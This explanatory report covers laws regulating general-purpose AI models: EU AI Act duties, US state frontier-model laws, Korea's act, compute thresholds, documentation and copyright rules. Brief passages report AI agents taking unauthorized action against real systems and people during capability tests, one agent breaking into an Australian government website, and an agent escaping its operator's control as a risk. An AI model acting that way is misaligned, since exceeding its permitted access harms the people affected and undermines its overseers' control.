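# Regulating general-purpose and foundation models: what developers owe, stricter options, and what the rules miss

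## What general-purpose models are and why laws address them directly

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. The same model can answer a tax question, write software, summarise a medical record or carry out a series of steps on a computer with little supervision. Researchers often call such models foundation models, and US lawmakers use "frontier model" for the most capable of them. A few developers, mostly in the United States and China, build the leading models, and far more businesses build on them.

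Until recently, no law dealt specifically with these models. Courts and regulators could apply product liability, data protection or industry-specific rules to an AI product, but this older law touched AI only incidentally, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 changed that, and California, South Korea, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. Depending on the law, developers must document their models, test them for dangerous capabilities, publish safety plans or report serious incidents, whatever their customers do with the model. Some legislators and researchers want to go further and require government approval before release, make developers liable for harm, or limit how capable models may become.

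### From model to product

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted so that the model turns requests into useful answers. An ordinary person needs other software to use it. The AI Act's explanatory preamble therefore distinguishes the model from the AI system, which is a model plus components such as a user interface. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, point out that most of the Act's provisions concern systems. The duties on general-purpose models are in a separate part, Chapter V.

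Suppose a developer in California trains a model and sells access to it over the internet. A customer's software sends a request to the developer's computers and receives the model's answer. A software company in Lyon uses this service to build a hiring tool. A supermarket chain buys the tool, and its recruiters use it to rank several thousand applications. Under the Act, the developer is the provider of the model. The Lyon firm, a downstream company, is the provider of a system. The supermarket chain is a deployer because it uses the tool under its own authority.

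The developer knows by far the most about the model. It holds the training data and the weights, and it can test versions that no customer receives. It can also retrain the model, train it to refuse certain requests, or withdraw it. The developer can see what customers send, within the limits of its contracts. But it knows little about hiring in French supermarkets, and may not know that anyone uses the model for that.

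The Lyon firm writes the standing instructions for scoring applications, connects the model to a database of applicants and designs the screen the recruiter uses. It can run test applications to check whether, for example, people with career gaps score lower. If they do, it can rewrite the instructions, add a correction or change supplier. It cannot trace the pattern to the training data, and if the model stays on the developer's computers, the firm can adjust the weights only if the developer sells that option. Scores may also shift when the developer replaces the model with a new version, and the firm will learn why only if the developer explains. The recruiter sees a ranked list and decides how far to trust it, while a rejected applicant sees only the decision.

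With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the Lyon firm could alter the model itself, including the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and the developer would no longer see what was done with it. Often the developer and the product maker are the same company. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that building a model into one's own product generally counts as placing the model on the market. An exception for some purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, usually fall under the rules for both models and systems. The Commission reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some kind of interface,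 which makes it a system as well.

### Regulating models or regulating uses

The case for duties on the developer starts with training, which establishes the abilities that every system built on a model inherits, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Because one model serves many purposes, no single application reveals all its abilities. The Lyon firm has no reason to check whether the model under its hiring tool could help somebody design a pathogen, and its staff probably wouldn't know how to check. Schwab and colleagues also give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the developer's choices of training data and safety tuning, but the images can appear wherever people have access to the model.

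The scale of their use strengthens the case for regulating general-purpose models directly. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a report for ZDNet Korea, describes the EU's reasoning that a general-purpose model goes into many services and a fault in it can spread to all of them, so the risk should be managed during development. If a thousand products use one model, a single repair by the developer replaces a thousand separate repairs, most of which would never be made.

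Some harm also occurs before there is any product to regulate. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorized action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A law on hiring tools or medical devices would not have applied to any of them.

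Those who would regulate only uses answer that a capability is not yet a risk. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a thief exploit them, and both may type the same request. The difference lies in who is asking, about whose computer and with what permission, and the developer often knows none of this. In the hiring example, whether a ranking is unfair depends on the job, the pool of applicants and the law of the country, so the developer could test for a long time without finding out. European product-safety law, the model for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, already focuses on uses. As Frohnapfel and colleagues explain, the maker of a system states its intended purpose and is responsible for the uses it could reasonably anticipate. A general-purpose model has no intended purpose in that sense. On this view, a duty to foresee everything will produce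 either paperwork or a model that refuses too much.

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, adds a political objection. Leicht argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed implementing its Act and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The US government considers control over domestic AI development strategically necessary, so no international instrument will bind it. Leicht concludes that countries without a frontier developer should focus on how companies deploy models. Their governments can inspect local banks, hospitals and supermarkets even if they have no power to license or tax a developer in California.

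Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different harms in mind. For unfair hiring or bad medical advice, rules on uses look better, and the developer's main contribution is to give downstream companies the information they need. The case for regulating only uses is much weaker for help with biological weapons, or for an agent that escapes its operator's control. Someone who sets out to build a weapon is already breaking the law, and a rule about use takes effect only after somebody has misused the model. This does not answer Leicht's objection, which concerns who can enforce a rule rather than who is best placed to follow it. The objection rests on a prediction that foreign developers will not comply in earnest, and the AI Act's duties are too recent to show whether that is correct.

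### How the EU came to cover models

The EU initially favored regulating uses. The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by what people would use them for and contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. A hiring tool counted as high-risk, but the draft had no category for the model underneath because the model's risk depended on what others built with it.

The two bodies that amend and adopt EU laws then proposed different ways to fill the gap. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT. It proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out how. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, proposing separate duties for providers of foundation models. These included identifying and reducing foreseeable risks and, for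 models that generate content, publishing a summary of copyrighted training data.

In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against this approach. They argued that the risk lies in the application of AI, not in the technology. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents on what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a young domestic developer to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Parliament's negotiators would not accept codes alone, and the dispute threatened the whole Act for some weeks.

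The compromise of December 2023 gave every provider of a general-purpose model some basic duties and placed heavier ones on providers of models with systemic risk. But it kept some self-regulation, because providers may rely on a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

California's legislature later took up the same question in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The legislature acknowledged that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. But it found that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently, so it made reporting compulsory.

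### The laws so far

At the start of December 2026 three such laws are in force, and two more start on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Start | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market | Providers document their models; those with systemic-risk models also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack |
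| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large frontier developers publish and follow a safety framework; all frontier developers publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year | Operators of very large, state-of-the-art systems assess and reduce risks and send the results to the science ministry |
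| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Duties close to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours and a compulsory filing with a state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties close to California's, plus compulsory outside audits |

Several of these texts have changed since they first passed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole operative article, so descriptions of the Act from 2025 are often out of date. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions almost word for word. New York has already begun to register the companies it will cover, 김 reports.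 In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws as similar enough to form a national standard in practice.

The American laws are narrower than the European one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on model developers, and the EU regime covers more models, more kinds of risk and more harms than any state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The AI Act also applies to providers wherever they are established, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

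Korea's law fits the pattern least well. Its safety duties attach to systems and to "AI business operators", which include companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. The duties apply only when a system was trained with very large amounts of compute, uses state-of-the-art technology, and is likely to have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the Korean ministry will make exceptions to its grace period only for serious social harm, such as loss of life. The law may soon change. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine amending bills filed between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One of them would let the state designate high-risk models for special control.

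The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment to the EU's Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the duties on many high-risk systems, including those for employment. The Act began with rules for uses of AI, but its duties on general-purpose models had already applied for almost a year by then. In the hiring example, the Californian developer therefore has obligations today, but most of the Lyon firm's do not apply yet, although its product does the ranking.

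### How few jurisdictions bind developers

Outside this short list, binding duties on developers are rare. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills, as of 30 July 2026, for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen addressed at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

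Only the EU and Korea had an economy-wide duty in force for providers to assess large-scale risks, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria had drafted bills with compulsory assessments, but none had passed. Elsewhere, governments often assigned the work to themselves, and 46 percent of the risk-assessment provisions fall on a public authority. Prohibitions address what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Most of these countries have in effect chosen to regulate uses, though perhaps more by extending older rules than by deciding whether to regulate uses or models.

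The survey's categories derive partly from the AI Act, which favours the EU's score, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the whole world, and they coded what texts require rather than what happens in practice. Policy is also changing. By mid-November 2026, 김 reports, Australia had announced plans for a law with independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a new regulator. Its government had learned from OpenAI in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website.

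For people outside Europe, much depends on whether European rules change the models they use. Schwab and colleagues present arguments on both sides. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full documentation only in Europe, at little extra cost. The other is that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market costs too much, so signatories will apply the measures everywhere. Both are probably right, but about different duties. A developer can limit documentation to Europe, but any change it makes to the weights affects every market where it sells that version of the model.

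## Which models and developers the rules cover

A developer needs to know which of these laws will apply to its model, preferably before it starts training. These laws all rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU uses it to sort models into tiers, while the American laws combine it with company size.

### Estimating training compute

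A language model learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer runs the model forward to make a prediction, then works backward to find how each parameter (another name for a weight) should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Training therefore takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

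C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same approximation for large dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those N should be the number used per token.

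Take two invented models, both trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- With 70 billion parameters, C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- With 400 billion parameters, C = 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

EU law treats the first example as an ordinary general-purpose model and presumes that the second has systemic risk. Neither reaches the American threshold of 10^26 operations, which would require a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters trained on the same data. The two examples resemble models that Meta released in 2024, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that training took just under 10^25 operations for the first and 3.8 × 10^25 for the second.

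A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer may use any method it judges accurate to within 30 percent.

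Which compute to include is more open to argument. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and the generation of private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety testing and experiments that only taught its staff something. It can also leave out the training of a larger model from which the new one learns, an exclusion that matters a good deal for small models.

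### The EU's two tiers

The AI Act defines general-purpose models without a numerical threshold, but the Commission set one in its guidelines, which do not bind the courts. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a very large dataset takes roughly that much compute. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its smallest reference models, which universities and non-profit groups had trained for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

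The criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a smaller model can be general-purpose if it has an unusually wide range of abilities.

The upper tier covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows that the July 2026 amendment did not change this threshold. The Commission must update it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

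A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Providers allocate computing time well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to notify the Commission before it had a model to test.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. Safeguards do not count, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, which the provider must do anyway. The heavier duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. They lapse if the Commission accepts the arguments, but it can reopen the case when the facts change.

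The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in an annex to the Act include the model's size, training data, types of input and output, benchmark results and number of users. A provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must keep a public list of systemic-risk models, according to the text of the Act reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy.

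The rebuttal could weaken the upper tier over time because the Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard. A 400-billion-parameter model was close to the frontier in 2024, but its provider could plausibly argue today that it no longer is, even though any help the model could give someone building a weapon has not changed. The Commission may resist such arguments, since it also expects the standard to reflect how risks evolve.

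### American and Korean thresholds

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, and "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have more. In California, a company with $400 million in revenue would not need a safety framework, even if it had the world's best model.

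In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which started from the same definitions as the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike those laws, the draft also set a minimum revenue of $50 million for ordinary frontier developers. The draft kept the states' $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers, as ArcaMax reported. The bill that followed in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), replaced that test with one that combines revenue and spending on AI.

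| Law or bill | Compute test | Further tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10^23 (indicative) | Generates language, or images or video from text |
| EU, systemic risk | Above 10^25 (presumption) | None; the provider can rebut, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold |
| California, New York, Illinois | Above 10^26 | For "large" developers, revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
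| Korea | At least 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology, and a likely broad and serious effect on life, safety or basic rights |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million; for "large" developers, above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, for "large" developers, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI; for "very large" ones, above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

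Korea's figure comes from the decree that implements its AI Basic Act. A system that reaches that figure must still meet the other two conditions.

The July bill also counts a developer as large only if it meets every test. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion on research and sold nothing would not qualify, however capable its model. The $50 million revenue condition does little to protect small businesses, because none of them spends a billion dollars on AI. It mainly exempts well-funded laboratories that have no product yet.

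### When a company that modifies a model becomes a provider

Downstream companies often train a model further for their own purposes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is using more than a third of the original model's training compute.

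Suppose the Lyon firm with the hiring tool downloads the 70-billion-parameter model and trains it further on old job applications. The number of parameters stays the same, so to exceed a third of the original compute, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, the firm would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original amount. A realistic run on one billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/15,000 of the original compute, so the firm remains a downstream company.

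If the firm can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, it uses a third of the threshold for the model's tier, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. For the Lyon firm, the limit would drop from 5 trillion tokens to about 80 billion. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore lower the limit at which its customers become providers.

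A company that does cross the threshold only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the company takes on the heavier duties.

This will rarely happen. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional, and fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the main training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The rule spares thousands of small companies a lot of paperwork. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk, since a short training run can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a change as significant, with little warning to a company that relied on the number.

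### How many models exceed each threshold

No public count is up to date, because developers seldom publish their training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Epoch AI also lists 33 models from twelve developers at or above 10^25, the threshold for the EU's upper tier, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. Only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26) had estimates above 10^26.

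Many of these figures are rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An outsider often can't tell which side of a threshold a model falls on.

The number of covered models will grow quickly if the thresholds stay where they are. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with plausible extremes of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The tier that the EU created for the few most advanced models would then include many ordinary ones. The number of covered companies will probably grow more slowly, because each leading developer releases several models.

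### Where compute misleads

As training methods improve, a given capability takes less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would drop below the EU's 10^25 threshold in about two years at the slow rate and seven months at the fast rate. Nobody can set a durable threshold with that much uncertainty. A fixed threshold also keeps old, inefficient models in the upper tier while newer models of equal ability stay below it.

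Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a larger one, also weakens the connection between compute and capability. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter distilled model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The distilled model scored 86 percent on a mathematics competition and Qwen3-235B scored 85.7 percent, although the larger model reportedly took nearly 60,000 times as much compute.

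That ratio appears to count only the distillation step. DeepSeek started from a model that Alibaba had already trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-235B uses only about 22 billion of its parameters per token, so training it on the same amount of data took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The real gap is closer to threefold, and both models fall in the EU's lower tier. The guidelines do still leave a loophole, because a developer must count the compute used to generate private training examples with its large model, but not the compute used to train that large model.

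Capability also depends on how much compute a model uses when it runs. A model can reason at length before it answers, or produce many answers and choose the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that does either. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The thresholds don't count this compute, which can change after release without any further training. Two customers can therefore get quite different capabilities from the same weights, depending on how much they spend.

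A model can be dangerous without being large or general. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a protein-design model from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and lack experimental support, and other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to the danger.

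Whoever is right about that, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk under the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, ESM3 doesn't qualify because it generates no human language. Yet the Act's preamble treats a billion parameters and broad training as signs of generality, and the annex on designation mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. Much of the gap therefore comes from the guidelines, which the Commission can revise on its own.

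But revising the language criterion might not be enough. Qureshi and colleagues give the smallest version's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold for a general-purpose model. They also report that it has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, which implies only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the version that anyone can download also falls below the compute threshold, and the Commission would have to treat it as one of the rare small models that are nonetheless general.

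Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate ESM3 under a broad reading of "general-purpose" and revise its guidelines to match. They also suggest amending the Act so that a model can be designated without being general-purpose, or using other laws, such as export controls. The amendment would take longest, but it looks like the better solution because "general-purpose" is a strained description of a model that only designs proteins, and a court might not accept it.

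### Alternatives to compute

Regulators could instead test what a model can do. The Commission says it may use benchmarks in future to decide which models are general-purpose, and its research centre has published six studies on the capabilities, categorisation and risks of these models, according to MLex. Capability is much closer than compute to what legislators care about. But every model would have to be tested to find out whether the law covers it. The results would also depend on how hard the tester tries, and a developer that wants to avoid being covered has little reason to try hard. Benchmarks also go out of date, and they can't settle before training whether a model is covered. A more general measure, such as perplexity (how well a model predicts text), avoids some of these problems but is still only a proxy for danger.

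The number of users, already one of the EU's criteria for designation, shows how far a fault could spread. That is useful for harms such as discrimination, where each additional user adds to the damage, but nearly irrelevant to biological weapons, where one user is enough. Also, nobody can reliably count the users of a model that people run on their own computers.

Rules could also apply to the company instead of the model, since much of what regulators want from a frontier developer, such as good security and honest incident reporting, depends on the whole organisation. A test based on spending would cover all of a company's models, including distilled ones and those used internally, and accountants could check it. But it would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply. The American laws do not really try this approach, because revenue matters only if the developer has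 already met the compute threshold. They therefore have the weaknesses of a compute test and also exempt companies with low revenue.

Legislators keep using training compute mostly because it is convenient. A developer knows the figure in advance and can calculate it in minutes. A high threshold also exempts nearly everyone who could not afford to comply. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present. Even Ansari, who wants rules for the compute that models use when they run, would keep training compute as a first filter.

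That seems right if someone can correct the filter's mistakes. The EU can remove a model through rebuttal or add one through designation, at least among models that count as general-purpose. The American state laws have no procedure for adding an individual model below 10^26, although California requires regular reviews of its definitions and New York's regulator can make rules. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the federal regulator could raise the thresholds but never lower them. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but as training becomes cheaper, more of the dangerous models will fall below the thresholds.

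## Documentation, training data and copyright duties

Article 53 of the AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model four duties, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees all four.

| Duty | What the provider writes | Who may read it | When it must be updated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation | How it built, trained and tested the model | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | When the model changes |
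| Downstream information | What the model can and cannot do, and how to build it into a product | Companies that build on the model | When the model changes |
| Copyright policy | How it complies with EU copyright law | The AI Office; the Code of Practice encourages a public summary | When its practices change |
| Training summary | Where the training data came from | Everyone, from the day of release | Every six months if training continues on new data, or sooner after a significant change |

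Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, but not from the other two.

### Documentation for regulators and downstream companies

Two annexes to the Act list what the first two documents must contain. The Code of Practice combines the lists in one Model Documentation Form, which companies can use to show that they comply, as the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The form marks each entry as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies.

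The form begins with basic facts such as release dates, architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output, licence and permitted uses. The provider then explains how it trained the model and why it made its main design choices. The entries on data cover its origin, how the provider selected and cleaned it, and how the provider looked for unsuitable sources and bias. Other entries record the time, compute and energy used in training.

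The Lyon firm with the hiring tool would see only part of this. It would learn what the model accepts and produces, how to connect it to other software, and in general terms what data the developer used. The entries on bias in the data, which matter a good deal for a hiring tool, are for regulators. So is the training compute figure, which the firm needs for the one-third test if it modifies the model. The firm can ask for more information if it needs it to understand the model's limits or meet its own legal duties, and the Code normally gives signatories 14 days to answer.

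Signatories also keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release. An investigator can then compare what a provider wrote at the time with what it says after something goes wrong.

### The copyright policy

EU law lets anyone, including a commercial AI developer, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has expressly opted out. The AI Act requires providers to identify and respect these opt-outs. But *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) explains that no common standard defines a valid opt-out. Poland requires a machine-readable form with metadata, Slovakia requires no particular form, and courts disagree on whether a sentence in plain language is enough.

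It is also uncertain whether the duty covers training outside Europe. The Act's preamble indicates that it does, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the point as unsettled. The question matters because most leading models are trained in the United States or China.

The Code's copyright chapter sets out specific measures for meeting the duty. A signatory writes its policy in a single document and assigns responsibility for it within the company. When it crawls the web (copies pages automatically), it must not circumvent paywalls or other technical barriers, and it must exclude websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers.

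Signatories' crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells named crawlers which pages to avoid. Signatories also commit to honoring other machine-readable opt-outs that standards bodies adopt or that an EU process identifies. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes efforts to agree on a list of these opt-outs.

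A robots.txt file applies only to the website that hosts it, so a photographer can block crawlers from her own site but not from a magazine's site that shows the same picture. The European Commission has therefore been studying a registry in which rights holders could record opt-outs for individual works, and software would recognise copies by their digital fingerprints. The crawling measures also cover only crawlers that a signatory operates or commissions, so they don't directly govern datasets that somebody else has already compiled.

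Models sometimes memorise training text and repeat it. In November 2025 a Munich court held in GEMA v. OpenAI that song lyrics a model had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies. The chapter requires signatories to take proportionate technical steps to prevent such output and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. These duties apply even when another company makes the final product, so the Lyon firm should receive a model with some safeguards already in place.

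Finally, signatories name a contact for rights holders and handle complaints within a reasonable time, unless they are clearly unfounded. The Code does not require signatories to pay the complainant or retrain the model. A rights holder who wants either still has to negotiate or go to court, and needs some evidence that the developer used the work.

### What the training summary reveals

The public summary is supposed to help with that evidence. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which requires more detail for some sources than for others.

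| Source of data | What the provider reveals | What it may withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, meaning those above 3 percent of the public data of that type; a general description of the rest | The size of each dataset |
| Works licensed from rights holders | Whether it has licences, and for text, images, audio or video | Partners, works and prices |
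| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Its own crawling | Crawler names, dates, types of website, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content | The other 90 percent of domains, and individual pages |
| Its users | Which products supplied data | How much data each supplied |
| Other AI models | Names of the models, if on the market | Names of models not on the market |

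The provider also reports the total amount of each type of data in one of three broad ranges. For text, the ranges are below 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. The provider does not have to disclose the mix of sources, or material that the model only looks up when answering a question.

The domain list may be the most useful part for rights holders. A company that crawled 20 million domains would have to name the top two million. Because a few large sites hold much of the web's text, the list would probably cover most of what the company collected. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

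In a January 2025 draft, the AI Office (2025) asked for a separate top-10-percent list for each type of data. In the final template, it asks for one list that is representative across types "where applicable". Bertuzzi (2025) warned in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the vague wording could encourage companies to disclose less.

### What one publisher could learn

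The website terms of a hypothetical regional newspaper in Slovakia have forbidden AI training in plain language since 2021, and in 2024 the newspaper added a robots.txt instruction disallowing OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. To find out whether OpenAI used its articles, the publisher opens OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The publisher finds two leads in the summary. OpenAI used text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and the publisher can search the archive's index for its own domain. But OpenAI does not specify which of the archive's many editions it used or which pages it kept after filtering, so a match would show only that the articles were available. The publisher can also search its server logs for visits from OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. The logs will not settle the matter either, because OpenAI dates the crawled material from about March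 2013, but was founded in 2015 and announced GPTBot in 2023. Some of that material must therefore have come from another crawler, which OpenAI doesn't name in the summary.

The template has a field for a list of domains, but OpenAI filled it with types of website, such as research repositories, government resources, "general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals". The newspaper might belong to one of the last two, or to neither. The template's options for licensed data are yes and no, but OpenAI added "Other" and wrote that it enters into broad partnerships, without naming a partner. If the newspaper had sold its archive to a data broker, it could not learn from these answers whether OpenAI bought it.

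The publisher does learn that OpenAI commits to respecting robots.txt instructions for GPTBot but does not mention opt-outs written in plain language. The 2021 terms may therefore have had no effect, and the robots.txt instruction came too late for anything already copied.

A complete domain list would have shown whether the newspaper was among the largest sources. If it was not listed, the publisher could have asked OpenAI directly, but the European Commission only recommends that providers answer such questions. Even a fully completed template would not show which articles OpenAI used.

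### How complete the summaries are

OpenAI's omissions are typical. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a scoring system with 242 questions about how complete, clear and usable a summary is. In January 2026, after an extensive search, they found only five documents to score, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Apertus, a family of open models from a Swiss public research project, scored 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33 and 25 percent, although Microsoft had not labelled its document as the summary that the Act requires.

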